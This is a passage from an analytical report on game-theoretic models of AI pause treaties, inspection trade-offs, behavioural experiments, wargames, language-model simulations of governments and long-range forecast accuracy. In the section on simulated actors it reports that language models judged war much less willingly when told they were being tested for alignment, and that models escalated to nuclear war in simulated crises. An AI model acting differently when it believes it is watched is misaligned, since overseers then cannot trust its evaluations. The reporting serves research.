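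The direction of the result is much more certain than the date. If a pause freezes capability but lets computing power grow, a follower that cheats later will catch up faster. This suggests that limiting the number of chips as well, a remedy outside Gan's examples, would stop the response window from shrinking, although inspectors would have to verify the limit.

### Why other models disagree

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented an early model of an AI race when few governments paid attention to advanced AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

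Suppose that $n$ teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $se$, where $e$ measures hostility from 0 to 1. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability $1/n$. The team has no reason to change its safety level when

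$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams, full hostility and $\mu = 2$, both choose complete safety. If each team knows its own capability, however, the formulas give a 33% risk of disaster, and if everyone knows everyone's, 42%. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities can be dangerous, because teams that discover they are close will cut corners to get ahead.

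The older model's finding that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge would be awkward for anyone designing an agreement around transparency, but it depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets luck play a part, and finds that public knowledge is still more dangerous when small leads almost settle the race. When luck matters more, public knowledge is safer, because states that learn they are far apart compete less hard and those that are close gain less from cutting safety. In the case the paper plots, the ranking changes at a "decisiveness" of 6. At that level, a state that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 against an equal rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 65%, whereas in the older model the same cut would make victory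 certain.

Information about danger could have different effects from information about capability. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a developer whose public warning about a risky project also gives a rival evidence that the project may be worth pursuing. In one numerical example, the rival pursues the project after 61% of public warnings, but after about 8% when developers can also report dangers confidentially. An agreement that requires developers to report incidents might therefore be safer if some reports went only to the inspectorate.

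Researchers also disagree about whether states need much persuading to pause. The usual argument for racing treats AI as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Gan assumes this ranking of outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject it in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, even for the likely winner, by more than its supporters admit, and that victory might not bring complete domination.

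In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for the risk of it to change a state's choice. In their model, two states either pause or race to superintelligence. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, in which case both states lose $C$. Victory is worth 1, and losing the race without a catastrophe is worth 0 when the winner takes everything.

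Suppose that the two are equally capable and face little technological uncertainty (0.1 on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use). If both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time, so racing is worth

$$0.82 \times (0.85 - 0.15C).$$

This is less than 0.5 once $C$ is above about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing is better only when $C$ is above about 8.9, by a similar calculation.

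| Cost of losing control, $C$ | What happens between equals |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever each expects |

Gan's example can be put on roughly the same scale. Before costs, victory is worth 5, a safe defeat 1 and catastrophe 0. The drop from defeat to catastrophe is a quarter of the drop from victory to defeat, which corresponds to a $C$ of 0.25. At full hostility, Armstrong and colleagues treat defeat as being as bad as catastrophe, so $C$ is 0. These low values help explain why the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut corners and why Gan's countries need inspectors.

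Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of $C$ is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 onwards. This evidence shows growing concern but doesn't compare it with the perceived value of winning, which may also have grown.

### Several stable outcomes

In the middle row of the last table, a joint pause and a joint race are both *equilibria*, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. The model can't predict which will happen. In Gan's game, too, each country will race if it expects the other to, even when monitoring is cheap and the response window is long. A proof that an agreement is supportable therefore shows that states could keep it, but not whether they would reach it. Researchers can study which outcome people settle on by having volunteers play such games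 for money.

### Promises and threats

A *commitment problem* arises when both sides would gain from a promise, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, so the other doesn't believe it. Inspections are one solution, provided the other side will respond to a breach.

The response also has to be credible. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 if it restarts its own programme and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so it restarts. These payoffs assume a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race. Gan's model of technical progress puts that chance at 80% for a race from the start of the pause. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join a race that would probably destroy both. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it from cheating.

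Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, which makes the threat to restart credible from month 6.1. With these risks, cooperation can be sustained only from then until month 10.4. If full-speed development by one country has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that cooperation can be sustained for only the first 0.1 months. These results show the model's uncertainty better than the 18.9-month figure, which is based on milder risks than those in the scenario.

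### When inspection is the danger

Gan assumes that the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, assume nearly the opposite, treating the inspection budget as negligible and focusing on what inspectors might learn. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. An agreement must be transparent enough for the monitoring state to detect cheating, but not so transparent that the monitoring state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned. In the simple inspection game, this puts a ceiling on the probability of detection. If deterrence requires $p = 0.20$, but any inspection that catches more than 15% of breaches would also show the monitoring state where to strike, no agreement is possible. Halving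 the cost of inspectors, which adds a year to Gan's pause, would not change that result.

Agreements can work without inspectors when states can see enough from outside. Coe and Vaynman show that such an agreement holds if the reward for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a breach is detected, is at least the expected gain from arming minus its cost. This fits the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each side could count by its own means, such as satellites. It also fits the period between the world wars, when the most successful limits applied to large warships, which were hard to hide from spies, although members broke even those limits.

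According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other governments that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war. The Baruch Plan faced a similar problem.

For AI, the severity of this trade-off probably depends on inspection technology. An inspector with full access to a company's computers could steal its most valuable models. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on secure chips, discuss processors that would sit beside AI chips and prove to outsiders how the owners had used those chips. If such a device revealed little else, it could raise the probability of detection without making the inspected state less safe. Nobody has yet shown that rival governments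 would trust one.

### Politics inside each country

All these models treat a state as a single player with fixed preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out much, including American presidential elections every four years, which can reward decisions that harm the country in the long run.

Political change can also make an agreement possible. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that upheaval in a rival's domestic politics makes them more likely. Suppose that, under strict monitoring, a state gains 1 from an agreement if its rival complies and loses 0.5 if the rival cheats. If the rival has a 90% chance of cheating, the agreement is worth −0.35 on average, and the state refuses it. If new leaders reduce that chance to 50%, it is worth +0.25. With weak monitoring, the state might lose 3 if the rival cheated,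 so it would still refuse. On Vaynman's account, uncertainty of this kind probably helped the United States and the Soviet Union to agree on their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. A model whose payoffs stayed at their 1983 values would not have shown that an agreement had become possible.

### How to test a model

*Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs to see how much the answer changes. In Gan's own analysis, the speed of computing growth and the cost of monitoring matter a lot, while doubling the time that full-speed AI development would take moves the date when cooperation stops being supportable only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. Varying the inputs with the least evidence is most useful. Gan sets the value of strategic control at 4, but no one knows how to measure this value to within a factor of two. With a value of 3, Gan's formulas make cooperation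 supportable until about month 30, and with a value of 8, until about month 11. With a value of 2, the temptation to cheat disappears.

Aarne and Petrie provide a simpler example. Their condition for a stable agreement is

$$U \times (1-d) \times q < 1,$$

where $U$ is the value of winning the race compared with keeping the agreement, $d$ is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and $q$ is the chance that the first state to cheat goes on to win. With $U = 1.5$ and $d = 0.1$, the agreement is stable as long as $q$ is below 0.74. Raising $U$ to 2 lowers that limit to 0.56. The formula can also go wrong at the extremes. If $d$ is high enough, no chance of winning would tempt a state to cheat. Aarne and Petrie call this unrealistic, because a state certain of winning could afford to slow down and be careful.

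Changing a model's inputs tests only one version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues could have tried every level of hostility without discovering that luck can reverse the effect of information, because their model did not include luck. Researchers therefore also need to compare models with different structures.

*Back-testing* means applying a model to past agreements. The researcher should set the inputs using only what people knew at the time, and check whether the model correctly predicts which agreements states reached and kept. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare their model with several historical races. In the late 1950s, for instance, the United States built missiles rapidly because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. It learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 publicly revealed that the two countries were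 close in satellite technology, and the American programme sped up. Both cases fit the model, but they don't test it, because nobody had measured how decisive a small lead would be in either race and the researchers already knew how both had turned out.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran would be a useful case for back-testing Gan's approach, because its negotiators also designed it around a response window. The agreement's limits were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The United States left in 2018, after a change of president, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. A model that included only the window and the quality of monitoring would have predicted that the agreement would last. One case can't refute such a model, but if many agreements ended this way, researchers would do better to study changes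 of government than to refine estimates of catch-up times.

Researchers can also derive predictions about behaviour from a model and check them before an agreement succeeds or fails. If Gan is right, countries in a long pause should ask for faster inspections as their stocks of chips grow, even when nobody has cheated. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the first serious AI agreements should cover things that states can observe from outside, such as the construction of very large data centres, and negotiators should disagree more about what inspectors may see than about who pays for the inspections.

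## Can an institution be tested on people or simulated actors first?

When a model has two stable outcomes, such as a joint pause and a joint race, researchers can pay volunteers to play a simplified version and see which outcome they reach. They can also assign groups to different rules at random, which nobody can do with real treaties. Because the groups don't choose their rules, this removes the selection effects that bias studies of treaty members. It is harder to establish whether results from a laboratory apply to governments.

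### Avoiding a catastrophe together

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. The chips represented cuts in emissions, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If a group bought too few chips, it crossed a threshold and every player lost €15.

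Without the threshold, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip is worth €0.50 to the group but only €0.05 to the player who pays €0.10 for it, so a selfish player would buy none.

A known threshold turns the problem into a *coordination game*, in which each player wants to contribute as long as the others do. Suppose a group needs 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each. A player who also buys 15 spends €6, receives €7.50 and avoids the loss. A player who buys none receives €6.75 and loses €15, so even a selfish player will contribute. But if the others buy nothing, one player can't reach 150 alone and has no reason to try.

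Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, and that the group has bought all 200. A player who buys one fewer expensive chip saves €0.95 but raises the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs that player €0.15 on average. Every player has the same reason to cut back, so purchases fall until only the 100 cheap chips remain. Catastrophe is then certain, so the cheap chips protect nobody and selfish players drop them too. The uncertainty has turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player ends up €15 worse off even though buying all 200 chips would have cost each of them only €1 overall.

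Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each. The threshold was either known or uncertain, and the loss was either known or somewhere between €10 and €20. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but they could break their pledges. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided catastrophe. Among the 20 that didn't, catastrophe was certain for 16 and at least 80% likely for the other four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, as the theory predicted, because the average loss was still €15.

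When the threshold was uncertain, the theory correctly predicted catastrophe but underestimated how much players would contribute. It predicted that they would buy no chips, but they bought a fair number, though too few to make the group safe.

### How much uncertainty is too much?

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied the width of the range with 500 more students. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range $R$ chips wide, withholding one chip raises the risk of catastrophe by $1/R$. A selfish player whose group has made itself safe will keep buying expensive chips if

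$$\frac{15}{R} \geq 0.95, \quad \text{so} \quad R \leq 15.8.$$

| Threshold | Average loss from withholding one chip | Groups of 10 that avoided catastrophe for certain | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 | 18% |

The collapse occurred between the second and third rows, as the formula predicted. The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. No group in the third row avoided it, although the two ranges look similar.

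This raises the hope that better science could rescue a failing negotiation by narrowing the range. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested that idea in a ten-round game. Each group of six had $240 in total and needed to raise either $120 or an unknown amount between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups with the unknown amount received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

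A warning that the threshold lay between $84 and $156 did not help. With a narrower range of $108 to $132, groups had an average 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe, compared with 42% without a warning and 90% with a known threshold. With only ten groups in each version, the difference between 61% and 42% could be random. Groups that received the narrower warning could have guaranteed that they avoided catastrophe if each player had given $22 instead of $20, but only a fifth of these groups raised that much.

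*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a newer experiment by the same team, in which the warning could also bring bad news. The 750 online players were in groups of five. Groups began with a threshold somewhere between 50 and 150 tokens, and some learned halfway through that it was really close to 150. These groups gave much more after the warning and were more likely to pass the original expected threshold of 100. But only 28% reached 150 after a moderately precise warning, and 36% after a very precise one. Among groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, 28% reached 150.

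The warning came late. A group that had given 60 tokens by the halfway point still needed to give 90 more, and the rules allowed it to give at most 100.

Even when groups knew the threshold was 150 tokens, 36% of them fell short, while every group reached a known threshold of 100. This is probably because players had less to gain from reaching the higher threshold. Each player started with 40 tokens and lost 90% of whatever remained if the group failed, so someone who gave nothing to a failing group kept 4. A player who gave an equal share in a successful group kept 20 tokens when the threshold was 100, but only 10 when it was 150. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, had predicted that treaties would typically fail when avoiding catastrophe brings a smaller net benefit, even if everyone knows the threshold.

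Some studies have found less harm from vague thresholds. In *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management*, groups sharing a resource cooperated about equally well whether they knew a range for the threshold or only that one existed. This result is compatible with the dividing line if groups in both conditions were already on the wrong side of it.

### Leaving something for later generations

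In the games described so far, the people who contribute also benefit. Long-run institutions often ask one generation to make sacrifices for a later one, which can't return the favor. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) turned this into a game in *Cooperating with the future*. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take no more than 50 in total, the pool refills for the next five players. Otherwise, all later generations get nothing.

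When players decided individually, 68% took no more than a fair share of 10. Yet only four of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation were still full, and none was full by the fourth. In another 20 games, players voted on how much to take, and everyone in the generation received the median (middle) amount proposed. All 20 pools survived until the games ended.

Voting helped partly because it required only a majority of each group to cooperate. If 68% of people cooperate and groups of five form at random, everyone cooperates in roughly 15% of groups, but at least three members do in roughly 81%. Voting also raised the share of people who cooperated to 88%, perhaps because nobody had to fear being the only one to hold back. At that rate, roughly 99% of groups would have a cooperative majority.

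Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, found a similar benefit with new players and a stricter limit of 40 units. Generations refilled the pool 17% of the time without voting and 88% with it. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the figures were 23% and 85%. Balmford and colleagues also ran simulations that applied the median rule to choices people had made without a vote, which separated the rule's direct effect from its effect on behaviour. With a known limit, the rule alone raised the simulated refill rate from 19% to 33%, and changes in behaviour accounted for the rest of the rise to 90%.

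Voting worked much less well when it bound only some players. In another version of the game by Hauser and colleagues, three players had to follow a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, only 1.5% of pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

International agreements resemble this partial version, since states can usually stay outside them. The experimenter could make a selfish minority accept the result, but no one can make the United States or China do so. The experiments give good evidence about how a binding vote affects a small group, but they don't show how to get governments to accept one. Governments also act through representatives, and Balmford and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which electing representatives led to less cooperation.

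### What wargames can and can't measure

A policy *wargame* gives people more freedom. They play governments, companies or agencies in an invented crisis, and a control team decides what follows from each move. A game about the hypothetical AI inspectorate might start with a report of a secret training run. The players might soon discover that the treaty doesn't specify who decides on a response, or that inspectors can't enter a data centre without help from the government they suspect. Wargames are best at finding such gaps. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opponent may think of some.

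One run of an exercise can reveal a weakness without measuring how often it would matter. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet with small boats and missiles. The controllers refloated the ships and restricted his next moves. The attack was a useful warning, but we can learn little from the eventual American victory because it depended on the controllers' rulings.

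Researchers need many games to measure an effect. Players in the same game influence one another, so each game counts as one observation, however many people take part. If a hotline would cut the share of crises that end in war from 50% to 30%, researchers would need roughly 90 games with the hotline and 90 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At ten players a game, that is 1,800 people.

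A few researchers have studied more than one run of a wargame. In 2018 the political scientist Reid Pauly examined declassified records of Cold War wargames and found that the American officials who played them were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer later ran the same crisis repeatedly with 580 players, varying whether each side could hack the other's nuclear command systems. They found no evidence that players struck first with nuclear weapons because they were unsure of their own systems. The greater danger came from players who were confident they could disable the enemy's systems and attacked its nuclear forces.

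That result is much stronger evidence than a single game would provide, but all the games used the same invented crisis. Running more of them would make the result for that crisis more precise, but wouldn't show whether it holds in a different one.

### Programmed players

An *agent-based model* replaces people with software that follows simple rules. Researchers use it mainly to show how individual choices add up. In an example adapted from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 states are deciding whether to join a treaty. One will join whatever the others do, one will join once one other has, one once two others have, and so on up to 99. Each new member brings in the next, and all 100 join. But if the state that was waiting for one other member waits for two instead, only the first state joins.

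The average willingness to join has hardly changed, but membership has fallen from 100 to one. A researcher who surveyed governments and averaged their answers would miss the fall in membership. The weakness of such models is that researchers have to supply the rules for how the simulated actors behave. Unless those rules come from good evidence about behaviour, running the model many times only explores the researcher's assumptions.

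Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can play a government without anyone writing rules for how it behaves. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that planners can also run many more wargames with them than with people alone. The models are useful substitutes for people only if they respond to changes in the situation much as people do.

The catastrophe game provides a fairly direct test of whether simulated actors behave like people. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues had groups of six people contribute money towards a known target over ten rounds. When failure carried a 90% risk of losing all their remaining money, half of the groups reached the target. At 50%, one in ten did, and at 10%, none. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, gave a version of this game to five language models. Four of them contributed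 roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also contributed when there was no risk and giving could only lose them money. Several models could identify which strategy paid better at each level of risk, but hardly changed what they gave. Predictions of human behaviour based on these models would have missed the main human result, that groups succeeded more often when the risk was higher.

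Comparisons with wargame players are more mixed. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts', but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. When the models simulated discussions within a team, the players agreed with each other to an unrealistic degree. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

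### The model and the prompt

The choice of model can matter more than the institution being tested. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 1,535 invented scenarios about AI risk. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. With the stories removed and only the payoffs left, the models chose the self-interested option 91% of the time on average. In games where two players had to pick the same option, shuffling the order of the options cut the success rate by 10.5 percentage points.

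Adding a single sentence to a prompt can also have a large effect. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began, "You are tested for alignment with human values". Without that sentence, the chance of winning had the largest influence on 17 of the models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12.

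An earlier study found that five language models were prone to sudden escalation in simulated crises, sometimes to nuclear war. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reports that two simple interventions greatly reduced escalation in the same game. This is encouraging for people who want cautious advice from a model, but it makes the simulations less useful for predicting how governments would behave, because the results depend so much on the instructions. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which simulates nuclear crises, similarly warns that a model restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another.

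Running a model thousands of times makes the average more exact for that model and prompt, but brings it no closer to what people would do. Testing a model against history is also difficult. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes a project that used language models to simulate the First and Second World Wars. A model that reproduced either war might just be repeating what it had read about that war.

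Cobben and colleagues came closest to testing institutions. They added arrangements such as binding contracts or a trusted mediator to their scenarios and measured how often six models chose the option that was best for everyone. The mediator raised the rate by 31 percentage points and contracts by only 3. In games of "chicken", where each side wants the other to give way, contracts increased the share of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, because models often pressed ahead when they predicted that the other side would give way. A treaty designer could reasonably check whether a promise of restraint by one side would tempt the other to take more risks, and then test that with people. These results don't justify concluding that governments need mediators more than contracts.

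Tests on language models are better evidence about AI agents than about people. If companies let such agents negotiate for them, an institution also has to handle the agents' fixed habits.

### From students to governments

Most players in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and officials may behave differently. In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues studied 102 policy and business leaders in a game where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. The leaders rejected low offers more often than students did. In 2022, however, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed 162 pairs of experimental results and concluded that scholars exaggerate the gap between political elites and the public. The experiments are therefore a safer guide to which of two rules works better than to the percentage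 of groups that would succeed under either.

Realistic stakes are harder to reproduce. Balmford and colleagues ran a voting experiment in which players could earn a bonus of at most $1. They cite evidence that larger stakes make little difference to behaviour, but no experiment can put a player's country at risk.

In theory, the stakes in the catastrophe game affect whether cooperation is stable. The dividing line of 15.8 chips is a loss of €15 divided by a saving of €0.95. If the loss were €150 and nothing else changed, the line would move to 158 chips, and cooperation would be stable even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. The finding that scientists must locate a threshold to within about 10% therefore depends partly on the sums the experimenters chose. Hurlstone and colleagues acknowledge that matching such figures to the real climate is extremely difficult. A designer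 can still use the formula to ask what a government saves by doing slightly less and how much that adds to its own expected loss.

Experiments may differ most from real institutions in how much time they cover. Players in a ten-round game face the same partners throughout and learn the result at the end of the session. Over fifty years, governments change, new technologies alter the costs, and the people who made a promise leave office. The voting game came closer to these conditions by using successive generations, but each one inherited the same rules, and no later generation could abolish voting.

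## How accurate are long-range forecasts of political change?

Researchers can't run a laboratory game for fifty years, but they can check forecasts that people wrote down decades ago. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why most of these forecasts are poor evidence. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, but didn't define "reliable". A 1980 forecast that the world's population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 was precise enough to check, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. But forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and usually nobody recorded what a simple extrapolation would have predicted at the time. Without this information, we can't tell whether a correct forecast took any skill.

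### Scoring a forecast

Researchers can score a forecast properly if it gives a probability for a clearly defined event. The usual measure is the *Brier score*. If $f$ is the forecast probability and $x$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$(f-x)^2,$$

averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

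Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes a treaty has a 70% chance of adoption, reporting 70% gives an expected score of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Exaggerating to 90% gives $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$, which is worse.

It is easy to get a low (good) Brier score when the event is rare. If 12% of a group of countries acquire nuclear weapons, a person who predicts that none of them will scores 0.12, and one who gives every country a 12% chance scores about 0.106. A forecaster has to score lower than both to show skill. The second person is perfectly *calibrated*, because events they call 12% likely happen 12% of the time, but they give Pakistan, which acquired nuclear weapons, the same chance as Sweden, which didn't.

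### Nuclear powers and borders after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 2022 he and his colleagues could score them all. In both years he asked how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them states, was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with a verifiable test explosion. In 1997 he added 40 questions about whether a region would break away from a state or a border would move. He chose these topics because they change slowly and have fairly well-known causes, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate.

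The samples were small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 13 and 11 of the 34 counted as proliferation experts because they said they had worked or published on the subject. Nine of the 34 counted as experts on borders. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

Over 25 years, the answer was yes for five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and nine of the 40 border questions (23%). The table gives the Brier scores.

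| | Nuclear status, average of 5, 10 and 25 years | Nuclear status, 25 years only | Borders, average of 5, 10 and 25 years | Borders, 25 years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the topic | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.097 | 0.15 |
| Non-experts | 0.057 | 0.08 | 0.092 | 0.15 |
| Giving every case the base rate | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Predicting no change | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Experts and non-experts both beat the base rate, which is impressive because nobody could have known that rate in 1988 or 1997. Experts did clearly better than non-experts on nuclear weapons but no better on borders. In their 25-year forecasts, the proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to test a bomb and 9% to the others. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

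This is real evidence of foresight over 25 years, but there is less of it than one would expect from the number of questions. The five nuclear "yes" answers come from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which appeared in both rounds. Tetlock and colleagues' reported averages and spreads imply that about half of the experts' 25-year lead came from giving those three countries higher probabilities. Their significance test also treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate evidence, although most are the same countries at different horizons.

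Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge their study's weaknesses and call it "unwise to draw sweeping conclusions" from this evidence. Forecasters had to answer in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero, so the data can't distinguish a risk of 4% from one of 0.1%. The questions were also fairly easy and the period fairly calm.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts put it at 11% within 25 years and non-experts at 18%. No one did, so the experts scored better. But this is only weak evidence that their forecast was more accurate, because the outcome had an 89% chance of happening if the experts were right and an 82% chance if the non-experts were. Had a nuclear war broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the non-experts. The two groups gave similar estimates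 for the next hundred years, with experts at 40% and non-experts at 42%.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest a different rule for catastrophes, the *logarithmic score*, which is $-\ln f$ when the event happens. If a war breaks out, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score about a fifth worse than one who gave it 10% (0.98 against 0.81). The first forecaster's logarithmic score is twice as bad as the second's (4.6 against 2.3). The logarithmic score therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss small risks.

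### Why did expertise help with only one topic?

In one of three commentaries on the study by political scientists, Daniel Treisman argued that expertise helps when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. An expert can check whether a state has the materials, skills and motives it needs to build a nuclear bomb, but borders move for many unrelated reasons, which makes the causes harder to learn.

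Etel Solingen suggested that the non-experts had reasoned like neorealists, who expect states with dangerous neighbours and enough technology to want a bomb. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to the commentaries, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked this against eight states that neorealists would flag. Non-experts did give higher probabilities than experts to six of them, including Saudi Arabia (14% against 6%) and Taiwan (7% against 1%). But they also gave higher probabilities to twelve other candidates that neorealists wouldn't flag (8% against 4% on average). They may have overestimated how easily any state could get a bomb, which is closer to the explanation in Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*.

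More than 90% of the forecasts fell on the right side of 50%, which Poast finds encouraging. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering no would have been right about 92% of the time on nuclear weapons and 85% on borders.

Poast's deeper objection is that a good theory predicts what will happen if something else does. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability if NATO dissolved. NATO survived and expanded, and Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate". That seems too generous, since nobody can score a conditional forecast when its condition is never met. But Poast is right that governments mostly need conditional forecasts, and the study contains none.

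Forecasting the adoption of an AI inspectorate seems more like forecasting a border change than nuclear proliferation. Adoption could result from a summit, an accident, an election or a bargain over something else, and forecasters have no checklist of materials to watch. On this evidence, specialists in AI treaties may forecast it no better than other well-informed people.

### Does short-range accuracy identify the best long-range forecasters?

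We can't check forecasts for 2100 in time to learn whose estimates to trust, but we can look for people who have accurately forecast events that have already been decided. The best known are *superforecasters*, named in the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments in the 2010s. However, Open Philanthropy points out that most of the project's questions had time horizons of only one to six months.

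The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested whether short-range accuracy could help outsiders choose between long-range forecasts. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with some questions due within a few years and others in 2100. They disagreed widely about the distant ones. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, and the median AI expert at 12%. The participants with the best short-range scores did not cluster near either figure, so their scores gave outsiders no reason to prefer one.

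The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had come due by mid-2025. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about long-range risk were all close to zero. For catastrophic risk, this is the tournament's most important result, because it removes the main reason for preferring one group's estimates for 2100 to another's.

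The test was weak, though, because thirty-eight questions give a noisy measure of skill and the participants were hard to distinguish by accuracy. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and the best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The test could have missed a modest link between short-range skill and sound long-range judgment.

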